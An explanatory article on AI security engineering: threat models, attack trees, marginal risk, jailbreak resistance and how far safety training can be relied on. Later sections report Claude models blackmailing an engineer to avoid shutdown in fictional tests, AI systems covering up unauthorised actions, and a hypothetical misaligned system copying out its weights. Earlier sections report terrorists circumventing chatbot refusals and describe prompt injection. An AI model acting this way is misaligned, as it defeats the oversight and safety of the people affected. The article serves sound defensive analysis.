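# Security engineering for AI safety: protecting AI systems against attack and misuse

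## Safety from accidents and security from adversaries

Security engineering is the practice of building systems that keep working when someone tries to make them fail. Banks, telephone networks and operating systems have needed it for decades. For artificial intelligence (AI), it covers measures to prevent people from using an AI system to cause harm, and to limit the damage when the system is deceived or acts against its operators.

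Most of the AI systems discussed here are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce new text. A model's behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. After the main training, the developer adds safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and to act on the developer's values. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. It can teach a model the style of legal contracts, for example, but it can also make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

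A model connected to tools becomes an AI agent, which can take actions as well as answer questions. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes an early agent, Operator, that looked at screenshots of a web browser and clicked and typed to order groceries and buy tickets. Security also depends heavily on who holds the model's weights. A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface, so the developer can monitor traffic, filter it and close accounts. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it in private and change it, including the parts that make it refuse harmful requests.

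### Average behaviour and the worst case

Engineers usually distinguish safety from security, although a security failure often causes a safety failure. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as protection from unintentional harm and security as protection from intentional harm. In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) also distinguish the two by what needs protecting. Safety work protects the world from the system, while security work protects the system from people who would exploit it.

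AI safety and AI security developed with separate funders and habits. The US National Science Foundation ran a programme on safe learning systems that excluded research on securing them against adversaries, while DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded that research. When Qi and colleagues searched the technical report for one of Meta's Llama models, they found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never in a passage about attacks on the model.

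The difference an adversary makes is easiest to see in older software. Anderson and Needham (1995), in *Programming Satan's Computer*, examined cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which computers identify users and authenticate transactions. Researchers kept finding bugs in well-known protocols years after publication, even though a protocol might have only two to five messages, because an adversary could alter the messages at will. Bruce Schneier (2001), in a foreword to *Security Engineering*, contrasted Satan's computer with "Murphy's computer", which has only random faults, and many programs can withstand those.

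A system that rarely fails by accident can still fail often under attack. Suppose a hosted assistant handles 10 million exchanges a day, 100 of them serious attempts at misuse, and fails on one harmful prompt in a million. If those 100 attempts were random draws from all harmful prompts, the assistant would give forbidden help about once in 10,000 days, or 27 years. A developer who tested it on 10,000 random harmful prompts would have a 1 per cent chance of seeing the failure. But people who want forbidden help search for a prompt that works, and whoever finds one can reuse it the next day and share it with the other 99. If all 100 use it, the assistant fails 100 times a day, even though 99.999 per cent of its exchanges are still harmless.

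Qi and colleagues put the difference in the terms of machine learning. Let L(θ, x) be the harm that results when a model with weights θ receives the prompt x. Work against accidents looks for the weights that make the average harm small over some distribution D of prompts; work against adversaries looks for the weights that make the greatest harm small over the whole set X of prompts an adversary could send:

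- average case: minimise over θ the mean of L(θ, x), for x drawn from D
- worst case: minimise over θ the maximum of L(θ, x), for x anywhere in X

Safety training, as Qi and colleagues describe it, belongs to safety rather than security. Developers collect a large set of forbidden requests and train the model until it rarely complies with them, but an adversary can use requests outside that set. Security researchers therefore judge defences more harshly, and a single attack designed around a defence is often enough to discredit it. No system can withstand an adversary with unlimited means, so a security claim has to assume limits on those means, and someone has to justify them.

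Rare failures can appear at scale even when nobody is searching for them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model may behave well in a small trial and still give out dangerous information somewhere among billions of requests. Their method estimates the probability that each test query will produce the unwanted behaviour. The largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, which allowed them to forecast failures at up to a thousand times the tested volume. This improves on counting failures in a test, but it only forecasts the effect of volume, and an adversary searching for the worst query can find it without sending that many queries.

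Measures against accidents are still useful. Qi and colleagues argue that critics who judge safety training only by attacks are wrong to dismiss it, since it does reduce accidental harm. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) calls mechanisms that make accidents rare but that a user can deliberately bypass "often essential", but excludes them from its definition of protection because they have little value against a systematic attack. A model's refusal would be such a mechanism if ordinary users never got past it but a patient user could talk the model out of it.

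### Where the hostility comes from

An AI system can face hostility from its user, from third-party content, and from the model itself. OpenAI used nearly the same division for Operator, asking what happens if the user, the website or the model is "misaligned", meaning at odds with the other two.

The familiar adversary is a user who asks for help with a fraud or a weapon, or who looks for a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. Motives vary more than the word "adversary" suggests. Qi and colleagues mention people who attack a system out of curiosity or for amusement, and cite the 2016 failure of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, as an example.

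An attacker can hide instructions in web pages, emails or files, and an AI agent that reads them may follow those instructions as if its user had given them. This attack is called prompt injection, and the user may be its victim. The attacker doesn't need access to the user's account, and no one in the conversation needs to intend harm.

It is hard to say whether the model itself is a source of accidents or an adversary, partly because people use the word "misaligned" in two senses. In OpenAI's account of Operator, it describes a model that makes a harmful mistake. Before adding safeguards, OpenAI ran the model on 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users, with nobody hostile involved, and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to undo. The rest included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder set for the wrong date.

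*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined for this purpose as a system that matches the top 1 per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper reserves the word "misaligned" for a model that knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. It treats harm caused by mistake as a separate problem that testing and other ordinary safety engineering can handle. "Knowingly" is used broadly enough to include a bias the model has learned as a kind of instinct, so classing a model as an adversary does not attribute malice to it. The paper groups risks by the defences that work against them, and a system that may knowingly work around a restriction calls for different defences from one that only makes mistakes.

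A person can also be responsible for a model's hostile behavior. Eric Rescorla (2026), in a working draft on AI security policy, warns that a model running on the user's own computer may behave maliciously if an untrusted party trained it. Human and AI threats can combine. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it copy its own weights out of the developer's computers.

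Some alignment researchers think the overlap goes deeper. Paul Christiano, whom *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset* quotes, holds that every alignment problem is a security problem and vice versa. One of his reasons is that an adversary will probably engineer any serious failure before an advanced system would fall into it by itself. If he is right, attacks by people give early warning of what models may later do unprompted. His claim is a prediction, and some failures, such as Operator's wrong date, happen without an adversary causing them first.

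### Principles from computer security

Computer security has no general method for building a system without flaws. Saltzer and Schroeder said so in 1975 and instead offered eight design principles, which they meant as warnings, not absolute rules. Four of the principles apply directly to AI systems.

*Least privilege* gives every program and user only the access their job requires. This limits the damage from a mistake or a betrayal, though it does not prevent either. For example, an agent that summarises a mailbox does not need permission to send mail.

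*Denial by default* means that a system refuses access unless a rule grants it. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (2012) gives the example of a shop's emergency exit, which lets people out in an emergency but never lets anyone in. The principle makes mistakes easier to notice. An error in a rule that grants access shuts out a legitimate user, who complains, whereas an error in a rule that forbids access lets in someone who should be refused, and nobody may notice. Safety training mostly takes the second approach, since the model answers unless it recognises a reason to refuse.

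*Complete mediation*, Saltzer and Schroeder's term for checking every access, rules out checking once and trusting from then on. They were suspicious even of systems that stored the result of an earlier check to save time, because the authority might have changed since. For an agent, a harmless first request is little evidence that the fortieth action is safe, because the agent may have read a stranger's web page by then.

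The fourth principle, *open design*, is the oldest. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs required that a military cipher cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. Only the key, which is small and easy to replace, should have to be secret. Saltzer and Schroeder applied the rule to computers and added a practical reason, that nobody can keep a widely distributed system secret. They also noted a common objection from people used to military security, who agreed that protection should not depend on the attacker's ignorance but would still have kept the design secret to make attacks harder and more likely to be detected. This objection is reasonable for hosted models, where a developer may have good reason not to publish exactly what its filters look for, but with an open-weight model the attacker already has the design.

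Saltzer and Schroeder were less sure of a further idea, the *work factor*, which compares the effort needed to get past a defence with the attacker's resources. There are 26⁴, or 456,976, four-letter passwords. That is enough to stop someone typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million a second would get through them all in less than half a second. They thought the work factor was hard to estimate because most defences fail when someone finds an error, and no one can say in advance how long that will take. Estimates of the effort needed to jailbreak a model have the same problem.

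### Where safety should sit

People who accept all of this still disagree about how much of the burden the model itself should carry.

On one view, the model itself should provide most of the protection against misuse. A model with sound values and good judgement will refuse to help a poisoner, much as a decent chemist would, so the developer's main task is to produce such a model. Critics have described this view more fully than its supporters have. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) call it an assumption so widespread that hardly anyone states it. They infer it from what people do: companies test models heavily before release, researchers hurry to repair brittle alignment, and policymakers look for a threshold of training computation above which models become dangerous. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, from the Knight First Amendment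 Institute, reports the argument that some outputs are harmful in themselves and that developers can deal with them most efficiently while making the model. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that this approach would also make accountability clearer, since a company would answer for harm only if its model's safety guarantees failed.

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the assumption. They argue that whether help is harmful usually depends on facts outside the conversation, which an adversary can leave out. Their main example is phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords or plant malicious software. A phishing email is an ordinary email about, say, an urgent deadline, with a link in it. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which is not part of the model's input, so a model could be sure of never writing a phishing email only by refusing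 to write emails at all.

Kapoor and Narayanan's argument concerns misuse that breaks no rule the model could apply. A more capable model would not solve this problem, because the prompt does not contain the missing information. The argument does not depend on jailbreaks, which they regard as potentially fixable. They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are wrong whatever anyone does with them. They first included intimate images made without consent, but withdrew that example when a reader pointed out that the model cannot know who has consented. They do not call alignment or red teaming (testing a system by attacking it) useless, but they conclude that defences against misuse must lie mainly outside the model, in places such as email scanners. They maintain this conclusion in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan,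 2026), noting that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months.

*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a 2024 reply, argues that the claim is too general. Some measures make sense in the model and others in the system or the setting around it, and deciding where each one belongs takes skill.

Google DeepMind's approach builds on both. To counter misuse, Shah and colleagues start by training the model to refuse harmful requests and resist jailbreaks. They would also like to remove dangerous knowledge from the model, but say that no workable technique has been found so far. They also monitor for attempted misuse, restrict the most dangerous capabilities to vetted users, and secure the weights against theft. Red teams then attack these defences, with advantages such as full knowledge of how they work, to compensate for the greater effort a real adversary might make.

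The plan has the same two parts when the model itself is hostile. The developer tries to train a model that pursues the intended goals, and then treats the result as an "untrusted insider", like an employee whose access the company limits and whose actions it logs. The training is meant to make harm unlikely, and the limits and monitoring are meant to contain it if the training has failed. Shah and colleagues add the condition that every frontier developer has to put such measures in place, because an adversary blocked by one developer can switch to a less secure system.

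## Writing the threat model

A threat model is a written statement of which harms to prevent, who might cause them, with what access and resources, and what the defender assumes. The *Threat Modeling Manifesto*, a short software security guide that Infosecurity Magazine applies to AI, divides threat modeling into four questions: what the system is, what could go wrong with it, what to do about that, and whether the result is good enough. Most of a threat model concerns what could go wrong, which a defender can work out for an AI system in six steps: name the harms, list the adversaries, list the access each could have, trace how that access could lead to harm, define what counts as failure, and write down the assumptions.

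### Harms

"Misuse" is too vague an entry in a threat model, because nobody could use it to tell whether the safeguards had worked. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), by Stephen Casper and colleagues, defines its threat more exactly. In a pre-mortem, analysts imagine that a disaster has happened and work back to the decisions that allowed it. Casper told Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, that an event counts as major if terrorists kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage. Some AI laws use the same thresholds.

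The pre-mortem covers cyber, biological and chemical attacks, the three kinds that most concern AI companies and government institutes. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that the companies should give conventional attacks similar weight, and the evidence so far supports this. A conventional weapon can kill more than 50 people, as the truck bomb in Oklahoma City did in 1995, when it killed 168. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for the US Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), two of the chatbots gave them feasible information for a mass-casualty car bomb and the other two for attacks on the electrical grid, each in less than 12 hours.

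### Adversaries

Each adversary on the list needs an estimate of skill, budget and patience. Lone attackers usually have little skill or budget. In July 2025 Jonathan Hall, who reviews the UK's terrorism laws, knew of only one person who had planned an attack in conversation with a chatbot, Jaswant Singh Chail. The journalist Nair recounts that Chail took a crossbow to Windsor Castle in 2021 to kill the Queen. Hall acknowledged that the lack of other cases might mean the issue was "overblown". A year later Tech Against Terrorism (2026), a monitoring organisation, had counted over 30 publicly known cases in which terrorists, violent extremists or other perpetrators of mass violence got operational help from AI, with links to more than 70 deaths.

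That count uses a broader definition than Hall's, and a link between AI and a death does not establish that the death depended on AI. Some cases are still allegations. ICCT's *"Tell me how to make a bomb": Terrorist use of conversational AI* opens with a Montreal teenager whom police suspected of planning a school attack, allegedly with AI. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes a shooter who allegedly planned an attack with ChatGPT. OpenAI's safety team had recommended contacting the police, but the company did not. A lone attacker may therefore go ahead even after the developer has noticed them.

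The best evidence about organised groups comes from a 2026 University of Cambridge report on Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in northeast Nigeria. Its author, Antonia Juelich, held 57 interviews with 27 former members in summer 2025 and early 2026 (Juelich, *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, 2026). The former members described both main factions using AI to identify captured weapons, improve explosives, and plan and review attacks, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The tools included ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

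Former members of one faction said that foreign operatives came to their camps between 2023 and 2025, handed out laptops and taught commanders to prompt and jailbreak chatbots. One session drew 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. Both factions set up AI units, which managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools; they sent questions to the unit, which sent back answers. When a model refused a request, trained users worked around the refusal, asked the outside trainers for help or switched accounts. Rating this adversary by the average fighter's skill would badly underestimate it.

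Juelich's evidence is testimony from former members of the group. She did not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities, claim that any attack would have been impossible without AI, or test the methods against the latest safeguards. Some of the help was bad. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* repeats her account of a faction that used AI to copy motorcycle jumps from a film so that fighters could clear trenches. Eighteen died in training and eight made the jump. The group's use of AI remained conventional, although some former members said the group had considered mass-casualty weapons.

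Some terrorism researchers expect AI to have a smaller effect. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that many feared uses are still hypothetical and that terrorists have historically preferred cheap, accessible and reliable technology. That preference is a good reason to doubt that many will attempt a biological weapon, but it gives little reason to doubt that they will use chatbots, which are cheap and accessible. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* takes a middle position and expects the effect to accumulate as groups exploit whatever AI is built into ordinary software.

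Cybercriminals vary more in skill. CoinGeek's *AI tools used for spam, not cybercrime* describes a Cambridge study of their forums, which found that AI coding assistants were mostly useful to people who could already program. The study would miss criminals who don't share their methods on forums. State-backed hackers, whom Anthropic blamed for a largely AI-run espionage campaign in 2025, have more money and patience than any of these. Insiders can succeed with little money or patience because their jobs already give them access.

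Profiling an attacker is harder when the attacker is the AI model itself. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) finds that a standard profiling method fails for AI agents. Analysts usually map a human attacker's associates and infer intent from ideology or motive. An agent has no associates, its intent depends on training that outsiders may not be able to inspect, and it could gather resources in hours rather than the weeks people take.

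### Access and paths

Casper and his colleagues end their pre-mortem with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled attack may happen. Casper told Pazzanese that such an attack will probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards. If so, the attacker's access to such a model matters at least as much as the attacker's skill.

A person using the chat window can only converse with the model. The same person can automate thousands of attempts through a programming interface. If they have access to a fine-tuning service, they can also try to weaken the model's refusals. Someone who has the weights can do all of this outside the developer's control. An insider may be able to copy the weights or switch off a filter. An attacker who uses prompt injection can work without an account by planting instructions in a page or email that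 an agent will read.

An *attack tree*, a method that Bruce Schneier popularised in 1999, maps the ways an attacker could use such access to cause harm. The attacker's goal is at the top, with ways of reaching it branching below. The attacker's cost is that of the cheapest branch if any one is enough, or the sum of the branches if all are needed. Suppose that forbidden help costs $500 of effort through a jailbreak of a hosted model, or $50 through an open-weight model that someone has already stripped of its refusals. If the open model's help is equally good, a better filter that raises the cost of the jailbreak to $5,000 still leaves the attacker's cost at $50.

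Attack trees work less well when nobody can list all the branches, and an adversary can word a request in more ways than anyone could list. The effort a jailbreak takes, like any work factor, is also hard to estimate. It can suddenly fall by a factor of thousands once somebody finds a jailbreak that others can copy.

STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg created in 1999, is a checklist of six threats: spoofing an identity, tampering with data, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. It suits the ordinary software around a model. Using a stolen account key is spoofing, and leaking a conversation is information disclosure. But a user who persuades a model to explain how to build a weapon has logged in under their own identity, altered no data and received the answer through the normal interface. One could call this elevation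 of privilege, but that label is little help in finding a remedy. Infosecurity Magazine adds that STRIDE assumes software that behaves the same way every time. With a model, the same prompt may fail on one attempt and work on the next, so a tester can give only statistical assurance.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains *ATLAS*, a catalogue of the tactics and techniques that adversaries use against AI systems. It supplies the AI-specific branches that STRIDE lacks. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) found that such catalogues mostly cover attacks on models and proposed adding the harm people do *with* models. It also suggested limiting public access to the expanded catalogue, since a full list of methods would help attackers too.

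Their report, for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares such threat-based catalogues with two other ways of organising a defence. A functional approach lists the activities an organisation must perform, such as governance and insider security, and ties them to outcomes. It gives some protection against unforeseen threats, but makes it hard to set priorities or judge whether known threats are covered. A lifecycle approach assigns measures to each stage from development to operation. It encourages developers to deal with problems early, but can omit activities that belong to no single stage, and it does not cover what outsiders are doing. A threat-based approach covers outsiders' actions but leaves out everything that is not an attack.

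Ee and colleagues recommend starting with the functional approach because NIST, the US standards agency, already had a detailed functional framework. They applied the functional and lifecycle approaches to leading AI companies' voluntary commitments from July 2023, and found gaps in governance, review before release, and monitoring and incident response after release. Starting with the functional approach makes sense for a company building a whole safety programme, but someone writing a threat model has to start with the attackers, and can use the other two approaches to look for gaps.

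### A worked example

Suppose the developer of the example service, which handles 10 million exchanges and 100 serious attempts at misuse a day, wants to know whether a low-skilled person could use it to make a biological weapon. The *harm* is a release that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The *adversary* has no laboratory training or accomplices, has a few thousand dollars, and is willing to spend six months trying.

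The table lists this person's possible *access* and *paths*. The classifiers in the table are separate, usually smaller models that label inputs or outputs as allowed or forbidden.

| Access | Path to harm | Safeguards | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Keeps asking, from several accounts | Safety training, classifiers, account bans | The developer can link accounts that belong to one person |
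| Programming interface | Automates the attempts | The same classifiers, rate limits, identity checks | No customer resells access without checks |
| Fine-tuning service | Trains the model to stop refusing | Screening of training data, tests of the resulting model | The tests detect weakened refusals |
| Weights | Runs a rival's open-weight model, or a stolen copy of this one | Protection against theft; no control over the rival's model | Nobody has stolen the weights; open models know less biology |
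| Insider | Persuades an employee to lift restrictions | Limited staff access, logs, approval by two people | A person without accomplices has no such contact |

A threat model needs a definition of *failure* that testers can apply. The service fails if one person, over any number of conversations and accounts, gets correct help with a step that would otherwise have stopped them. This is a better rule than counting every forbidden sentence as a failure, which would include textbook facts and wrong answers stated confidently.

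To apply that rule, the developer must know which steps stop people. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that knowledge has rarely been the only barrier to building such a weapon. Few groups want indiscriminate killing, which could alienate the communities they depend on, and those that do still face material and organisational obstacles. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, cites experts who say that making a viable biological agent takes specialised knowledge, controlled materials and repeated hands-on experiments. It also reports that chatbots can help people, especially those with some background, piece together open information and check whether a plan is feasible. The developer should therefore add a second adversary to the threat model, a person with a biology degree, who may gain more from the same answers.

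In an invented example, the low-skilled person using only books and search engines has a 5 per cent chance of arriving at a correct plan, then a 10 per cent chance of getting the materials, 2 per cent of succeeding in the laboratory and 50 per cent of carrying out the release. The chance of completing all four steps is 1 in 20,000. If the service without safeguards raised the chance of a correct plan to 50 per cent, the total would be 1 in 2,000. If it also coached the person through laboratory mistakes, raising the chance of success there from 2 to 10 per cent, the total would be 1 in 400. Blocking the coaching would remove four-fifths of that risk, even if the service still helped with the plan.

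The *assumptions* come last, and each should be specific enough that events could prove it wrong. "The adversary works alone" is worth stating because it can be false. Boko Haram's commanders, for example, could turn to outside trainers when a model refused to help.

### Marginal risk and its baseline

*Marginal risk* is the harm a release adds to what people could already do without it:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

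The related term *uplift* refers to the help itself. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* defines it as the margin between what a person could assemble from ordinary public sources and what the model provides, and counts gains in speed and reliability as uplift. Speed matters because, as Adam Hadley, director of Tech Against Terrorism, told the German broadcaster DW, "a determined person will eventually find most information". The information that GAO obtained was not new, but the chatbots turned it into viable plans within hours, when the work might otherwise have taken weeks or months.

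Marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline. In the worked example, 1 in 20,000 people would succeed with books and search engines and 50 in 20,000 with the unprotected service, so the service's marginal risk is 49 in 20,000. If a rival releases an open-weight model that would let 40 in 20,000 succeed, the service's marginal risk drops to 10 in 20,000, although the service has not changed. If an open-weight model matches the service, the service's marginal risk is zero, even though the danger to the public is 50 times what it was before either model existed.

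A developer who compares each release only with the best rival model can report a small increase in risk every time, even as the total risk keeps rising. Comparing each release with books and search engines avoids this problem but exaggerates how much risk one more model adds when several are already available. The threat model should give both figures and date them, since a new open-weight release can make the smaller figure obsolete within months.

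### Common errors

Many mistakes in threat models come from imagining the attacker as one person at a chat window. Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 models with requests based on real terrorist use, and open models stripped of their safety controls complied with almost every request, according to a summary by Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention body. If a developer publishes the weights of a model that it also offers as a chatbot, even careful filtering of the chatbot does not prevent misuse of the published model.

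Another error is to assume that each attacker tries only once. DW reports that 32 per cent of requests across all 27 models produced usable information, and that a simple rewording raised this to 42 per cent. These were single prompts with no follow-up, so they provide little evidence of what a persistent attacker could obtain. GAO's investigators did persist, and they still got their plans despite triggering safeguards on every platform, including account suspensions.

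In the example service, counting failures by attempt gives a very different result from counting them by person. Suppose the safeguards stop 99 per cent of attempts, and the 100 attempts a day come from 20 people who each try five times. The failure rate per attempt is 1 per cent. Over 30 days, each person makes 150 attempts. If every attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, each person has a 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 78 per cent, chance of succeeding at least once, so roughly 16 of the 20 would get through. The chance would be lower for someone who keeps sending the same failed prompt and higher for someone with a trainer.

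Threat models also tend to leave out the possibility that a refused attacker may switch to a different chatbot. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes a test of ten popular chatbots with scenarios such as school shootings and political bombings. Eight helped the would-be attacker in more than half of their responses, and only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time. A refusal still delays the attacker, and the next model may give worse help. But a developer that counts every refused user as a prevented harm overestimates its safeguards. Developers should list rival models as an attack path, even though they can't block it.

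## How far to rely on the model's own training

A language model learns to refuse harmful requests, and how reliably it refuses depends on how it learned. After its main training, the model just continues the text it receives, and it will continue a request for a poison recipe as readily as one for a soup recipe. In safety training, the developer collects harmful and harmless prompts, has people or another model judge possible answers, and adjusts the weights to make approved answers more likely. With enough examples, the model also refuses many harmful requests that were not in the collection.

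It is hard to know what rule a model has learned from its training examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) explains that developers who train on labelled examples use their written rules only to label them. The model never sees the rules and has to infer them from the examples, which many different rules would fit. Suppose every harmful request in a training set contains the word "explosive" and no harmless one does. A model that refuses every request containing that word will do as well in training as one that recognises dangerous requests. After training, though, the first model will refuse to help a mining engineer who uses the word and will help someone who describes a bomb in other words. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) tries to remove such shortcuts by pairing harmful queries with harmless ones whose intention is reversed, and reports both better resistance to attack and fewer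 needless refusals.

Training can also be shallow. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) cites several studies in which the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of an answer largely determined whether the model refused. An attacker who can influence how an answer begins may then get the model to finish one it would otherwise have refused to give.

A model's safety training can fail in an unfamiliar setting even when no one is attacking it. When Anthropic tested its Claude 4 models as agents in fictional dilemmas, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) largely attribute this to the models' safety training, in which nearly all the examples were conversations where the model had no tools. They hypothesize that a model without relevant safety examples falls back on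 what it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about disobedient machines. In one of the tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

A developer can add examples to close such gaps once people report them, but has to guess at the others.

### Reasoning about the rules

OpenAI addressed this by teaching the model the rules directly. It started with a reasoning model, which writes out a chain of thought before it answers, and trained it to be helpful without any safety data. It then gave the model prompts together with the relevant policy text, so that its reasoning referred to the policy. OpenAI deleted the policy text from the resulting transcripts and fine-tuned the model on the rest, which taught it to recall the policy and reason from it without being shown the text. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, a second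 model with access to the policies scored the answers.

In an example OpenAI published, a user writes to its o1 model in a simple cipher, asking how to take payments that the police cannot trace. In its chain of thought, the model decodes the message and recognizes the attempt to trick it, then refuses. A filter that looked for forbidden words would have missed the request because the text was encoded. Across OpenAI's benchmarks, o1 improved at resisting jailbreaks while also refusing fewer harmless requests.

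It is less clear whether the written reasoning has this effect. Ri and colleagues ran four open-weight reasoning models on thousands of harmful and harmless prompts. They read each model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning and used a simple statistical model to predict whether it would refuse. Given one prompt the model later refused and one it later answered, the statistical model rated the refused prompt as the likelier refusal 84 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

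Ri and colleagues also cut the reasoning off after its first fifth and had the model produce eight answers from that point. If q is the share of those answers that are refusals, 4q(1 − q) measures how much the answers disagree, from 0 when all eight match to 1 when they split evenly. The average was below 0.2, about the level at which 19 answers in 20 agree. The majority outcome was the same with reasoning switched on or off for 70 to 97 per cent of prompts. Where reasoning did change the outcome, three models complied more with both harmful and harmless requests and the fourth refused more of both, so none became better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

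Ri and colleagues acknowledge that an early decision is not a flaw when a request is obvious, and their models are much smaller than the leading hosted ones. Their results are also compatible with OpenAI's, because training on written reasoning could improve the judgement a model forms as it reads the prompt, even if the reasoning it then writes seldom changes that judgement. Still, a developer should not treat a careful-looking chain of thought as a second check.

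### The case for training

A filter catches the attacks its designers anticipated, but a model that understands the purpose of a request can also refuse one disguised in a new way. Sometimes only the model can do this. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests leading models, warns that an attacker could converse with a capable model in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model does not understand. Relying on the model in such cases is risky because its training may not carry over to situations unlike the examples it learned from.

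Experiments by Kutasov and colleagues give the best reason to think that training can make a model less likely to cause harm. They trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material and then gave each copy fictional opportunities to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Without the extra training, the model took these opportunities 22 per cent of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining very similar opportunities reduced this only to 15 per cent. Training on examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its values reduced it to about 3 per cent.

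The most efficient training examples were the ones least like the test. In them, a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, and the model answers in line with Anthropic's constitution, a statement of how Claude should act and why. Three million tokens of these examples worked as well as 85 million tokens of the temptation examples, which had brought the rate down to about 1 per cent. The quality of the answers mattered most. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the rate was 19 per cent.

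Training a model on near-copies of a test can hide a problem. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial temptations similar to those in its blackmail tests, and the model hardly ever resorted to blackmail in those tests. In situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training.

All this concerns a model's own misconduct. Nobody in these scenarios was rewording a request until it worked, so the results provide little evidence about jailbreaks. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is more relevant. In that study, AI agents devised training methods against ten failures, including compliance with jailbreaks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they outperformed the methods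 of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But a failure has to be well characterised before anyone can train against it this way, and an adversary can look for failures that have not been characterised well.

A later assessment from Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

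The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the obvious kind of training generalised badly, and claimed only that better training material generalises better. They wrote that their evaluations could not rule out situations in which Claude would do serious harm. But by May 2026 Anthropic had applied the improved methods to every production model since Opus 4.5, so if training still often generalised poorly in December, those methods had not solved the problem.

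### The record under attack

The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak, one that works on most harmful requests in a field, in every system it has tested. With such jailbreaks, its testers got answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

Some systems have become harder to break. In tests of safeguards against biological misuse on two models released six months apart, an expert broke the first model's safeguards in 10 minutes with a public attack. Breaking the second model's safeguards took over 7 hours and required a new attack. The UK government's December 2025 press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, described this as "a roughly 40-fold improvement". The comparison covers only two systems in one of the most heavily defended fields, and not all of the improvement came from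 training, because companies had also added classifiers around their models. The AI Security Institute expects a novice to need far longer than its experts.

The same model can resist jailbreaks well in one field and poorly in another. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the Institute's team, describes a model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Recent models from different developers took between about 30 minutes and 5 hours to jailbreak. Attack time, which Davies calls a "pretty rough metric", depends on who is attacking and what they already know.

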